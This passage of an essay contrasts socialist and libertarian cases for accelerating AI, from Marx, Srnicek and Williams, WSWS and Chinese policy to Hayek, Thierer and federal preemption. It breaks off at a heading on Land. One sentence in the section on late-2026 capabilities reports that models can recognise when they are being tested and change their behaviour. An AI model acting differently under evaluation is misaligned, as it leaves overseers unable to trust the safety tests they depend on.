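# Left-wing and right-wing arguments for accelerating AI, and the assumptions they share

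## What accelerating AI means and where the idea comes from

Accelerationism is the view that the way to get past society's present problems is to push its technological and economic tendencies further. The philosophers who first held it were thinking of capitalism as a whole, but in the 2020s the argument has centered on artificial intelligence. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), an editorial in the journal *Science*, uses "AI accelerationism" for the idea, which has become more popular in Silicon Valley, that AI development should speed up "without restraint" to bring about radical social change.

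People who agree on almost nothing else give this advice. The socialists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams want a society in which nobody needs a job to live well. In their 2015 book *Inventing the Future*, they wrote that automation "should be enthusiastically accelerated" as a political project of the left. AlgorithmWatch's *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI* notes that this line seems to fit generative AI. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), the pseudonymous writers Beff Jezos and bayeslord want free markets to find the uses of each new technology and expect regulators to fail at it. The notes are a founding text of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022 and wants free markets to develop AI as fast as possible. Techno-optimists, who hold that technological growth is the main source of human welfare and that slowing it causes deaths,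 also want AI sooner.

Some socialists and some libertarians both say that AI should come faster, though they disagree about who should own data centres and what government is for. This is partly because they share premises that are hidden by their political differences, and partly because they mean different things by "faster".

The agreement is also narrower than it looks. Socialists who want more AI seem to be a minority on the left. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, from February 2026, describes a left-wing press that has largely settled on the view that language models only string together statistically plausible words. The writer Cory Doctorow calls such a model a "spicy autocomplete machine". Many people who want faster AI also do not call themselves accelerationists. The word comes from a small theoretical tradition, which a minister who wants more data centres next year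 may not know.

### Three meanings of "accelerate"

Accelerating AI can mean making AI systems more capable sooner, which takes more research, larger data centres and fewer rules on releasing models. It can also mean getting AI into use faster in offices, hospitals and factories. *Acceleration is not a strategy* (Powell and Jung, 2026), written for the progressive British think tank IPPR, combines the two meanings by using "AI acceleration" for both growing the AI sector and speeding up deployment.

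European governments have been pursuing both. According to Powell and Jung's timeline, in 2025 Britain delayed its AI bill and announced a £2 billion plan for computing power, and the EU moved to ease its AI Act. But capability and use can advance at different speeds, and lately they have. Powell and Jung cite a finding by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that several sectors use AI far less than they could. AI would probably keep spreading through the economy for years even if every laboratory stopped training new models tomorrow.

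The difference matters for safety arguments, meaning arguments that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and therefore needs restraint, oversight or delay. Many of these concern systems more powerful than today's, so someone can want to pause work on stronger models and also want current ones used in every clinic.

Accelerating can also mean changing direction. In physics, a car that turns a corner at constant speed is accelerating, because velocity includes direction and acceleration is any change in velocity. Williams and Srnicek use a similar idea in *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013). They criticize capitalism for moving fast only within fixed limits, and call for an acceleration that is "also navigational".

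Powell and Jung also want AI development to change course, but they call this "directionism" and contrast it with acceleration. They report that 85 per cent of AI applications are meant for general process improvements and only 15 per cent for specific problems in specific sectors. In health care, developers concentrate on treatment and administration and neglect prevention. So the demand to steer AI towards public purposes, which counted as accelerationism in 2013, had come to count as a corrective to it by 2026.

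In *A Marxist heresy?*, Cunningham (2015) criticised the manifesto, writing that "'speeding up' and 'steering' should not be confused". He seems right, because the navigational definition is too broad to rule much out. Under it, a government that halved the pace of AI research and directed the rest to preventive medicine would be accelerating.

Left and right agree on less once these meanings are distinguished. *We Need to Move Beyond Robot Doomerism* (2026), an article in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, favors an automated society in which states and worker-owned enterprises use technology for public ends. It supports spreading the technology faster, provided that its ownership changes. Beff Jezos and bayeslord, the founders of e/acc, think this kind of steering is nearly impossible because an economy is too chaotic and too poorly observed for anyone to control from the top. Both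 camps are impatient with people who want to hold the technology back. The Jacobin article argues that fear of robots hinders the fight for democratic control of them, while the founders of e/acc think "fear-mongering" hinders the market.

### From Marx to e/acc

Karl Marx gave a reason why an opponent of capitalism might want more of it. Understanding it requires two of his terms. Productive forces are the tools, skills and knowledge people use in production. Relations of production determine who owns and controls the means of production. In AI, the chips, trained models and engineers' know-how are productive forces, while a company's ownership of the models and its contracts with its staff are relations of production.

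In the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), Marx argued that property relations at first help the productive forces grow but later become their "fetters", which begins an era of social revolution. He added that no social order disappears before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for. Anyone who believes this and dislikes the present order has a motive to speed up that development. But Sayer (1987), in *The Violence of Abstraction*, pointed out that the preface either leaves its key terms undefined or defines them in terms of one another, so the plain definitions above come partly from later readers.

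In the passage of his 1857–58 notebooks known as *The Fragment on Machines*, Marx described how machines turn the powers of labour into powers of capital. He also drew a more hopeful conclusion, in lines collected in For Work / Against Work's *Fragment on Machines*. Once direct human labour stops being the main source of wealth, hours of labour must stop being its measure. An economy that pays people by the hour then loses its rationale, which is why socialists who favour automation keep returning to these pages.

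The French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari seemed to turn this expectation about history into a tactic. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), written after the failed uprising of May 1968, they asked whether the revolutionary path was to withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised poor countries to do, or to go further into it and "accelerate the process". They called what markets do to a society deterritorialization, which roughly means detaching people, goods and desires from the places and customs that held them. According to Cunningham, the idea was new because it gave up on rational planning by a socialist state and relied on capitalism's own corrosive force.

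In *No Speed Limit*, Shaviro (2015) defines accelerationism as the argument that "the only way out is the way through". He thinks later readers took Deleuze and Guattari's passage out of context. Deleuze and Guattari also held that capitalism dissolves order while forcibly re-imposing it, so more market would not necessarily mean more freedom.

Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, had no such reservations. In the 1990s he and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group formed there in 1995, combined the French texts with cyberpunk fiction and rave culture, and added the idea that the whole process was heading towards machine intelligence. The socialist goal became less prominent, and Land dropped it in his later writings. His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) describes commerce and industry as driving each other in a runaway loop, with mankind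 as its "temporary host, not its master".

This comes close to technological determinism, the claim that technology follows its own course and shapes society, whatever people choose. Shaviro discusses a related idea in Marxism, disparagingly called economism, which holds that capitalism will inevitably give way to communism. He denies that Marx believed this, since Marx thought that every tendency comes with counteracting factors that can even reverse it. If nobody can steer or stop the process, it is also unclear what urging people to accelerate it would achieve, yet Land writes that the point of analysing capitalism is "to do more of it".

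Benjamin Noys, a critic of accelerationism, brought the name into general use with his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*, though Monoskop's *Accelerationism* lists a blog post he titled "Accelerationism" from October 2008. Noys summed up the French books of the 1970s as a politics of "the worse the better". His label grouped scattered writings into a single position that people could criticize and, before long, adopt.

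Williams and Srnicek's manifesto of May 2013 launched left accelerationism, the socialist version, which wants to take automation out of capitalist control and use it to free people from work. Cunningham observes that the earlier French thinkers drew on Marx's description of capitalism dissolving everything solid, while the new accelerationists returned to his 1859 argument that an economic system eventually holds back the productive forces it helped develop. Williams and Srnicek added the idea that technology can be separated from the economic system that produced it. Land called this separation "wholly artificial", arguing that whatever reliably drives acceleration is capital. That makes his claim true by definition, so it doesn't settle whether a publicly owned laboratory, for example, could build good models.

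In May 2022 Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism" on Twitter. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that several users replied asking what it was. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, dates the first newsletter defining the movement to 31 May. The notes by Beff Jezos and bayeslord followed on 10 July.

With effective accelerationism (e/acc), accelerationists began to promote AI in particular and to oppose people who want to slow it down because of existential risk. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not qualify. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* reports that effective accelerationists often dismiss worries about existential risk. They regard technological stagnation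 as the greater danger.

It is hard to say how much e/acc owes to the older tradition. Near the end of their notes, its founders credit Land with emphasising that capitalism is a form of intelligence. But they base their case on thermodynamics and do not mention Marx in it. The newsletter of 31 May denied that e/acc was the same as right accelerationism. Land's reputation among technology investors has since strengthened the connection. Marc Andreessen, one of the best known of them, lists Land as a "patron saint", according to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*.

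Some on the left think the right stole accelerationism from them. The Chinese scholar Lu Zhoulai made this case in a lecture, and Lu (2026) argues in *卢周来：技术加速主义不是资本主义未来的答案，而是问题本身* ("Technological accelerationism is not the answer for capitalism's future but the problem itself") that the American right hijacked a left-wing idea from 2018 onwards. His dates are not quite right, because Land was celebrating capitalist speed long before 2018, and Williams and Srnicek wrote their manifesto partly to win the idea back from Land. Lu's view that the right now has more momentum is better supported. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) likewise finds that the left-wing movement has faded into "more sober and restrained forms", while e/acc has carried the name into the upper levels of the corporate world.

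Since the late 2010s, white supremacists have also used "accelerationism" to mean violence intended to make society collapse. Noys compares this to the Italian far right's "strategy of tension" in the 1970s. The white supremacist doctrine is unrelated to the arguments for faster AI.

### What AI can do in late 2026

Much of this literature is older than the AI systems people now apply it to. In 2013 Williams and Srnicek complained that capitalism was developing only "marginally better consumer gadgetry", which nobody would write today. Powell and Jung cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that, by the spring of 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a skilled engineer nearly 12 hours. As of December, the strongest models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading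 AI companies. Control of these systems has not kept pace. Models can recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, which makes safety tests harder to trust. Everyday use also lags, and a British government department found adoption concentrated on the easy cases.

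## The socialist case: automation as a way out of wage labour

The socialist case for automation starts from the premise, which almost nobody disputes, that machines let people produce the same amount with less work. The dispute is over who gets the time saved. Suppose an insurance office employs 100 people for 40 hours a week, and a cheap AI system then halves the labour it needs to process its claims. The owner could dismiss 50 people and keep their wages as profit, or everyone could stay and process the same number of claims in 20 hours a week for the same weekly pay.

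Socialists expect private owners to use automation to cut staff rather than hours, because competition pushes them to. A company that halved hours at full pay would still have its old wage bill, and a competitor that had dismissed half its staff could undercut it. The owners therefore keep the saving as profit, and some of the workers lose their jobs. If the workers or the public owned the whole industry, they could take the saving as free time without being undercut. So anyone who wants people to work less should want more automation, along with common ownership.

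If ownership stays the same, automation just produces more of the first outcome. Some socialists reply that automation will itself undermine capitalism. Others want to take over the companies first, or at least secure an income for people who lose their jobs.

### Marx and the "general intellect"

*The Fragment on Machines* already contains most of this argument. Marx begins with the difference between a tool and a machine. A worker guides a hand tool, so the quality of the work depends on the worker's skill. An automatic machine has the skill built in, and the worker only supervises it and guards against interruptions. The machine's owner therefore owns knowledge that used to belong to craftsmen.

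That knowledge comes from society as a whole, since no single firm discovered all the mechanics and chemistry its machines rely on. Marx called this accumulated knowledge the "general intellect" and thought the growth of machinery showed how far it had become "a direct force of production". *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, an article in the journal Radical Philosophy, sets the phrase beside British writing and caricature of the 1820s, including a drawing of a giant automaton striding with a broom. Large language models fit Marx's description better than a loom does, because developers train them on text and code by millions of people who never worked for those developers. Marx also wrote that capital takes this general progress "free of charge", and many authors now make the same complaint about AI companies.

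Marx divided the working day into necessary labour, which covers the worker's own upkeep, and surplus labour, which benefits the employer. If a machine cuts necessary labour from six hours to three in a twelve-hour day, the day stays twelve hours long and surplus labour rises from six hours to nine. Marx could therefore claim that the most developed machinery makes people work longer than they did with the crudest tools. But he also thought that capital was "quite unintentionally" reducing the labour society needs to a minimum, and that workers could not free themselves without this reduction.

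Marx argued that workers would benefit from automation only if they took control of their own surplus labour. Society would then measure its wealth in free time. He quoted an 1821 pamphlet's claim that a nation is truly wealthy when its working day lasts six hours instead of twelve. He expected people with more free time to develop their abilities and so become better at the work that remained, though he did not expect work to turn into play, as the French utopian Charles Fourier had hoped.

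It's unclear how far these pages can support the argument. *Marx against Marx*, in the journal tripleC, argues that their main theme is fixed capital, roughly the machinery and buildings a business keeps using, and that the general intellect appears nowhere else in Marx. The article also finds that the Fragment departs from the main line of his thought, and Marx never published it. A bigger problem is that he predicted production for exchange would break down but explained little about how. Industry has mechanised enormously since 1858, and people still produce for exchange. A defender could reply that human labour is still the main source of wealth, and that AI may be the first technology to change this.

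### From the manifesto to "luxury communism"

In their 2013 manifesto, Williams and Srnicek listed the automation of "intellectual labour" among the signs that capitalism would soon be unable to maintain living standards. They also recalled the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 forecast that capitalism would cut the working day to three hours, and said that work had instead spread into the rest of life.

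Williams and Srnicek accused Nick Land of confusing speed with acceleration. Their own "navigational" acceleration would let a society explore goals the market doesn't offer. To make this possible, they wanted the left to learn economic modelling and data analysis, plan the economy that would follow capitalism, and reprogram the platforms that run production, finance and logistics. One of their models was Project Cybersyn, a Chilean attempt in the early 1970s to manage state industry with computers. They conceded that it failed, as similar Soviet experiments had, and blamed the political and technological constraints of the time. That explanation is fair for Cybersyn, which ended with the military coup of 1973, but such a short project isn't much evidence that this kind of planning works.

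Williams and Srnicek denied that they were techno-utopians. They thought the left should accelerate technology because it was "needed in order to win social conflicts", but they also thought technology would never settle those conflicts by itself. The manifesto's three medium-term goals are political, and none involves building technology. The first is an intellectual network modelled on the Mont Pelerin Society, which helped spread free-market ideas after the Second World War. The other two are popular control of the media and a new working-class movement that would unite scattered groups of insecure workers.

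*Inventing the Future* turned this into a programme for a post-work society, one in which nobody depends on a job. It has four demands:

- automate as much work as possible
- shorten the working week and share out the remaining work more equally
- pay everyone an unconditional and generous basic income
- weaken the work ethic

The demands support each other. People with a basic income can refuse bad jobs, so employers have to offer more to fill them. Higher wages make machines a better investment, so employers automate more, and society needs fewer hours of labour. This partly closes the gap in the basic argument, since people have an income before the machines replace them. Srnicek and Williams had dropped the word "accelerationism" by then. Srnicek later said that they didn't just want everything to go faster, and that arguing for a shorter working week "is arguing for people's lives to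 slow down".

The book assumed that employers had to be encouraged to automate, which was reasonable in 2015, when wages were stagnant and labour was cheap. Technology companies now spend vast sums on AI without anyone raising wages to encourage them, so the left no longer needs to do much to advance the first demand. The shorter week, the basic income and the attack on the work ethic remain distinctively socialist, and none of these requires AI to improve faster than it already does.

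Aaron Bastani, a co-founder of the British left-wing outlet Novara Media, was more optimistic about the technology. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) he argued that automation, solar power and other advances were pushing the cost of labour, energy and many goods towards zero, and that companies could stay profitable only by keeping these things artificially scarce. His central demand is universal basic services, meaning free housing, transport, education, health care and information. He prefers these to a basic income because people who receive cash still have to buy what they need on the market. He also wants local governments to support worker-owned businesses.

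In June 2019, Novara Media's *The Left Must Embrace the Radical Potential of Technology* complained that many environmentalists dismiss any claim that capitalism holds back human ingenuity as a plea for a "misguided technological fix". Some of these environmentalists have a point about Bastani's list. AI could plausibly make information and some medical advice almost free, but housing is expensive largely because of land, materials and planning rules, and better software would do little to lower the price of land. At least for housing, Bastani's programme would rely mostly on public building and redistribution.

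### Who makes the case now

The science writer Leigh Phillips thinks socialists should be the real techno-optimists and have let investors take over the role. His *Where Has the Left's Technological Audacity Gone?* (2025), excerpted in RealClearBooks on 13 March, opens with the viral success of the e/acc manifesto. The socialist answer to e/acc draws on the argument in Phillips and Michal Rozworski's *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019) that profitable things and useful things only partly overlap. For example, drug companies largely abandoned research on new antibiotics because a patient takes them for only a week or two. If the pursuit of profit leaves useful technologies undeveloped, a socialist can claim to want more technology than an investor does.

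This argument works well for antibiotics but less well for AI in general, which investors are not neglecting. It better supports building the particular AI systems that markets do neglect, which is closer to what the manifesto called navigation than to speed.

The most enthusiastic adopters of AI on the far left are probably the Trotskyists of the World Socialist Web Site. On 12 December 2025 they launched Socialism AI, a chatbot that answers questions about Marxist theory and history. Their *Introducing Socialism AI* (2025) compares the chatbot to Lenin's newspaper Iskra and calls the technology "augmented intelligence", on the grounds that it automates and amplifies human intellectual work.

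When some readers objected, David North replied to one of them, a film historian, in WSWS's *Science vs. suspicion and fear*. North accepts that AI systems strain the environment and produce shallow content, but says these problems come from profit, advertising and military competition, "not from the existence of the technology itself". He points out that nineteenth-century socialists answered the sensationalist press by starting their own mass newspapers. He also calls "anti-AI phobia" the "political first cousin of the anti-vax hysteria". This comparison is weak because clinical trials show that vaccines protect the people who take them, while North has no comparable evidence that AI benefits workers when their employers adopt it.

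*Socialism AI answers the New York Times* (WSWS, 2026), which the chatbot wrote, sets out the WSWS programme using demands from an earlier article on the site. The programme demands that no employer lay anyone off because of AI, that the working week shrink in proportion to productivity with no loss of pay, that workers control the introduction of new technology, and that the state expropriate the major technology companies. An April statement (WSWS, 2026) also blamed mass layoffs on capitalism, "not the development of technology". The chatbot's article opposes moratoriums on data centres because they would "freeze the development of a tool" that could free people, and it quotes Trotsky's 1926 remark that "the wage-slave can only be freed through the machine".

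The WSWS rejects a deliberate slowdown, but two of its demands would probably cause one. The same article reports that Meta is cutting 8,000 jobs while spending $145 billion on AI infrastructure. If companies could not dismiss anyone because of AI, and their staff could veto each new system, many would have less reason to buy AI and investors would have less reason to fund it. Public funding could replace the lost private spending, but the WSWS would then be relying on its fourth demand to undo the effects of the first and third.

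The Communist Party USA is more hesitant. The longest discussion of automation on its website is *AI's potential to change society* (Case, 2026), by the former electronics worker and union organiser John Case, which carries a notice that his opinions are not necessarily the party's. Case argues that capitalism depends on scarcity, and that as AI pushes the cost of producing something towards zero, it becomes abundant, nobody can profit from selling it, and wage labour in that sector declines. He forecasts that manufacturing workers and farm labourers will disappear altogether.

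Part of Case's evidence is shaky, because he treats AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as capable of original and abstract reasoning when it is a specialised tool. Software is also an obvious counterexample to his economics. It costs almost nothing to copy, yet it has made its owners extremely rich because they control who may use it. Case half admits this when he imagines a single owner to whom everyone in the world pays rent, an outcome he says the working class must act to prevent. But he has also predicted that much of this class will vanish, and workers whom no employer needs cannot win much by going on strike. This is a serious difficulty for any socialist who wants automation before common ownership, since workers would give up their main source of power before they had used it.

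AI poses another problem for Marxist economics. According to the labour theory of value, a good's value depends on the human labour needed to make it, and profit comes from labour that employers do not pay for. Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concedes that AI's implications for this theory look bad at first. Case asks whether machines can now contribute something creative of their own and leaves the question open. The argument for automation does not depend on the answer, because the insurance office saves the same hours whatever the source of value.

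Case does not ask anyone to speed AI up. He expects demand for it to overcome every obstacle, and he ends by calling for the United Nations to control it. *The AI dialectic*, a talk the party's co-chair, Cambron (2025), gave in Beijing, also focuses on control. CPUSA's *The dual nature of AI* holds that AI could "uplift humanity" under socialism but entrenches inequality under capitalism. That is a reason to want socialism soon, but hardly a reason to want more AI before then. Another essay on the site, CPUSA's *Nationalization* (2026), even denies that nationalising AI is the answer.

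Workers have often been less keen on automation than socialist theorists have been. Solidarity's *AI demands a class struggle response* (2026) describes Marxists as torn between the future uses of a technology and its "bad present". It cites an issue of the newspaper *News and Letters* in which industrial workers wrote about automation. They feared for their jobs, expected managers to gain more control over them, and resented union leaders who were helping management introduce the machines.

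### China's "new quality productive forces"

Chinese government policy uses the vocabulary of Marx's 1859 preface. Xi Jinping first used the phrase "new quality productive forces" on a tour of Heilongjiang province, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Developing New Quality Productive Forces in Light of Local Conditions* (2025), and party publications have repeated it since. The official definition, in China Daily's English version (2024), is advanced productivity led by innovation. Its main hallmark is a large rise in total factor productivity, meaning growth in output not explained by extra labour and capital.

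Xi also told the Politburo in January 2024 that the relations of production must adapt to the productive forces. This is orthodox Marxism, but the adaptations he listed are less orthodox. In CSIS's translation, *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Accelerating the Development of New Qualitative Productive Forces* (2024), they include a "high-standard market system", a freer flow of production factors, more opening to foreign business, and an income distribution system that stimulates capital and data as well as labour. Xi wants better markets so that the productive forces can keep growing, whereas Marx expected them to outgrow the limits of private property.

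The Chinese government favours accelerating AI, or at least its deployment, more plainly than any of the Western socialists do. In August 2025 the State Council (2025) called for AI to drive "revolutionary leaps for productive forces" across the whole economy. SESEC's *China Officially Released "AI+" Action Plan* (2025) gives the targets as over 70 per cent adoption of applications such as AI agents by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030.

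But this policy aims for full employment, not freedom from wage labour. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation of the current plan, gives the market "the decisive role" in allocating resources and includes a chapter on promoting full employment. It counts 62 million new urban jobs among the achievements of the previous five years. Caixin Global (2026) reports that a separate government employment plan, issued in June 2026, lists the rapid advance of AI among the challenges to address. Zou (2026) notes in *China to streamline its employment structure* that this plan would also use AI to help people start businesses. Srnicek and Williams, by contrast, wanted to weaken the work ethic. The two programmes mostly share the term "productive forces" and a belief that societies should develop them.

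### What Srnicek and Williams say now

By 2017 Srnicek had given up on the word "accelerationism", which he had helped to popularise. He told Gureev (2018), in *Beyond Endless Winter*, that it had become useless, "liable to mean anything to anyone", and he doubted that its left and right versions had a common basis. He also argued that capitalism could no longer significantly develop the productive forces, and he thought another "AI winter", when progress and funding dry up, was quite possible.

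Private companies have instead developed AI faster than almost anyone expected, which badly damages the claim that capitalism holds technology back. A socialist can still argue that capitalism develops the wrong technologies or shares out the benefits unfairly, as Phillips does, but these are different complaints, and neither implies that AI should be developed faster. Srnicek also said in 2017 that the real threat from AI was monopoly, a claim that has held up much better and is now central to his position.

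In The Blockchain Socialist's 2026 podcast *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*, Srnicek argues that AI strengthens the existing technology giants because success in it requires data, computing power and money, which they already have. Google, whose search business many people expected chatbots to ruin, has put AI into its search engine and makes its own chips and models. He thinks even OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on the larger companies.

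Srnicek calls attempts to ban AI "political non-starters", since rival companies and rival countries would all have to agree. He doesn't expect protests to stop data centres either, but he supports the protests because they give local people bargaining power. A town can demand that the developer guarantee electricity prices, upgrade the grid, build renewable power and pay its taxes in full. But he says Maine's legislation against data centres made no difference to the companies, because they could build in Texas. A town whose site is easy to replace can't demand much, so the strategy probably works best where power and grid connections are scarce.

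Srnicek proposes that the left aim to prevent a massive concentration of power and to make sure that AI benefits workers. For the first aim, he wants open models, common technical standards and a right for people to take their data from one AI service to another. The second depends mainly on workplace struggle. He mentions reports that Meta records its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements, the kind of data a company would need to train an AI agent to replace them. Marx described much the same process in the Fragment, where employers divide a craft into ever simpler operations until a machine can perform them.

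Srnicek still wants people to work less, with a social system that gives them a decent life when they do. He also thinks that AI will transform the economy more slowly than many of its users expect. He never asks for faster development in the interview, and he worries about a race between the United States and China. But he insists that AI is a transformative technology and that the left must take part in the discussion to have any influence over it. When the host described the Trotskyists' chatbot, Srnicek called it "a nice little experiment".

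Williams has changed his position less. He told AlgorithmWatch that full automation would require AI to be under the "control and direction of the people", presumably through a state or an international institution, and that the left has to understand the present industry as a financial enterprise first. Few parties have adopted these ideas. Germany's Social Democrats promised in 2024 that digital productivity gains would shorten working hours, then dropped the phrase from their 2025 platform. Die Linke, further to the left, put its demand to share the benefits of AI fairly at the end of a 60-page manifesto.

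### Saito's objection: can socialists simply take the machines over?

All these plans assume that socialists could take technology built for profit and use it for something else. The Japanese Marxist Kohei Saito, who argues for a communism without economic growth, denies that Marx believed this. In *Marx in the Anthropocene* (2022), he criticises the traditional view for treating the productive forces as "neutral forces that can be taken over by the proletariat". He argues that capitalism changes the labour process itself. For example, a warehouse system that times each worker's movements has its owner's priorities built into it, and would still time them if the workers owned the warehouse.

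In *AI, Marxism & productive forces*, published in Links, the Austrian Trotskyist Michael Pröbsting raises this objection against Bastani, Srnicek and Williams. He adds that owners decide which technologies exist at all, citing long-lasting light bulbs and smartphones, which he says nobody makes because they would be less profitable. He even calls AI a case of productive forces turning into destructive ones. But he holds that the productive forces drive history "in the last instance", so he rejects the idea that technology is neutral while keeping much of the theory behind it.

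Marx's writing supports both sides. In one passage of the Fragment he says that capital turned the tools it inherited into machinery, a form that suits it, which is Saito's point. A few pages later he denies that machinery is the same thing as capital. He writes that machinery would still be useful if it stopped being capital, and that capitalism need not be the best social arrangement for using it. He also says that machines make workers dependent only because workers relate to them as wage labourers.

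Williams and Srnicek never claimed that technology was neutral. Their manifesto describes today's platforms as "biased towards capitalist social relations", but says people can reprogram them. Saito and the post-work writers therefore disagree mainly about how much socialists would have to rebuild, and the answer is likely to differ between parts of the AI industry. A public body that took over a data centre could immediately use the same chips for medical research. It could probably also keep a general-purpose language model after changing some of its training. An agent trained to monitor and replace a company's staff would be much harder to adapt to a socialist use.

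## The libertarian case: markets as the best guide for AI

Socialists who want automation expect the public to direct it, but libertarians doubt that any public body could know enough to do so well. They would rather let developers and their customers find out what AI is good for. People tend to conflate three separate arguments for this. Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority can collect the knowledge it would need. Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, argues that anyone who wants to restrict a new technology should have to prove their case first. Nick Land holds that capital and technology already steer themselves and don't need human purposes. Hayek's and Thierer's arguments are fairly compatible, but Land's is hard to reconcile with either, although e/acc draws on him.

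### Hayek: nobody knows enough to plan

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against the central planning of whole economies because no single mind has the knowledge it requires. Knowledge of resources, techniques and preferences is scattered among separate people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces, and much of it concerns passing local circumstances. Hayek granted that if one mind had all this knowledge, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living from cargo steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half full. A planning office would not hear about the empty hold in time. Statistics would not help either, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may decide what someone should do.

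Hayek therefore wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". That person still needs some information about the rest of the economy, and prices supply it. Suppose a source of tin dries up, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. The price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less tin, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

The same reasoning would apply to a regulator that had to approve each use of AI. A clerk at a small haulage firm knows, as the regulator does not, that customs forms take up an hour of her day. She can try a chatbot on them this afternoon and cancel the subscription if it fails. The argument is probably stronger for general-purpose AI than for most machines, because even a language model's developers can't list what their customers will do with it.

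The argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities. Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, though he added that someone would still have to choose the experts. Whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen is a scientific question, and the people who test models know much more about it than the clerk does. Prices don't help, because they only reflect costs that a buyer or seller has to pay. If criminals use a model to harm strangers, the clerk's subscription costs the same as before.

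Hayek's argument is also about who decides, and it implies nothing about how fast AI should improve. It supports acceleration only if people left to themselves would choose to go faster. That is a reasonable assumption while investors spend as much on AI as they do now, but their spending could change.

### Thierer: innocent until proven guilty

In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer argues that the law should default to permissionless innovation, which lets people try new technologies and business models unless someone shows good reason to stop them. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which lets regulators restrict a technology before anyone has established that it causes harm.

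The default matters because neither side can prove much about a technology that hardly anyone has used yet, so whoever carries the burden of proof will usually lose. *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes a Hawaii bill that would adopt the precautionary principle for AI and require innovators to show that their work "does not cause harm". Almost no useful product could meet that standard if the state applied it literally, and even a kitchen knife would fail.

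Thierer's main reason is that people learn by trial and error. Engineers release a product, see how it fails and fix it, so a law that forbids the release also prevents them from learning. Rules written in advance may ban harmless things. They also miss harms that nobody predicted, and they go out of date. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that the US government had never updated 68 per cent of its regulations. He would rely mostly on remedies that apply after something has gone wrong, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

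These remedies suit many AI failures. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund policy, a court can make the company pay. They work badly when the damage is too large for the company to pay for, or when nobody can trace it to a particular model. Some supporters of permissionless innovation would also weaken these remedies. *Counterpoint*, an essay in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, recommends relying on existing law, including lawsuits over defective products, but also expanding intermediaries' immunity from liability for what third parties do with their services. If AI developers counted as intermediaries, victims of misuse would lose one of the remedies that are supposed to make advance rules unnecessary.

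Thierer accepts exceptions. In 2022 he wrote that the strictest precautions suit harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", and gave autonomous weapons and some police profiling as examples. In the *Weekend Interview* published by the R Street Institute, the free-market think tank where he works, the list ends with "irreversible, and catastrophic". With "or", a catastrophe could justify precaution even if it were unlikely or far off, which would allow much of what people worried about existential risk are asking for. With "and", the harm must also be probable and immediate, so hardly any warning about future AI would qualify. The interview's wording may just reflect how people talk, but a legislator would have to choose between the two versions.

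In practice Thierer opposes their main proposals. He calls limits on computing power a "war on computation" and warns that precaution has essentially regulated nuclear energy "out of existence". That is an exaggeration, since reactors still produce nearly a fifth of American electricity. He also suspects that large AI companies support regulation to protect themselves from smaller competitors. This is a fair worry about licensing, because a large company can afford lawyers that a start-up can't, but it doesn't show whether a given rule would prevent harm.

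In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect AI to be even harder to regulate than earlier technologies, and they present Thierer's approach as one possible response. As an example of poor foresight, they cite forecasts that solar power would level off, which were wrong for more than a decade while the industry grew by roughly 25 per cent a year. Regulators who predict that badly will write bad rules. But courts also have trouble keeping up with AI, because a lawsuit can take years and the developer may replace the model several times before it ends.

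### One national rule or fifty experiments

American libertarians now put much of their effort into stopping states from regulating AI. In his R Street interview, Thierer counts 820 AI bills pending in the United States. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he urged Congress to act promptly on a national framework. Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asked Congress in January to temporarily override certain state AI laws while it works out a lasting national policy. On 20 March, the White House recommended that Congress preempt state laws that obstruct AI. The Free State Foundation's *White House to Congress* (2026) welcomed this as a way to replace a patchwork of state rules without heavy-handed regulation in advance.

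This seems inconsistent with the rest of the case. Fifty states trying fifty sets of rules is a kind of trial and error, and people who distrust central authority might be expected to like it. Libertarians answer that a company selling a single model nationwide has to satisfy the strictest state, so one state's experiment binds everyone. The organisers of the hearing where Thierer testified evidently had California in mind, since they asked in its title whether America would get a national strategy "or Californication". The answer is good where companies can't easily vary a product by state, as when they train a large model, but much weaker for rules on how a local hospital or police force uses one.

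### Land: a process with no purpose but growth

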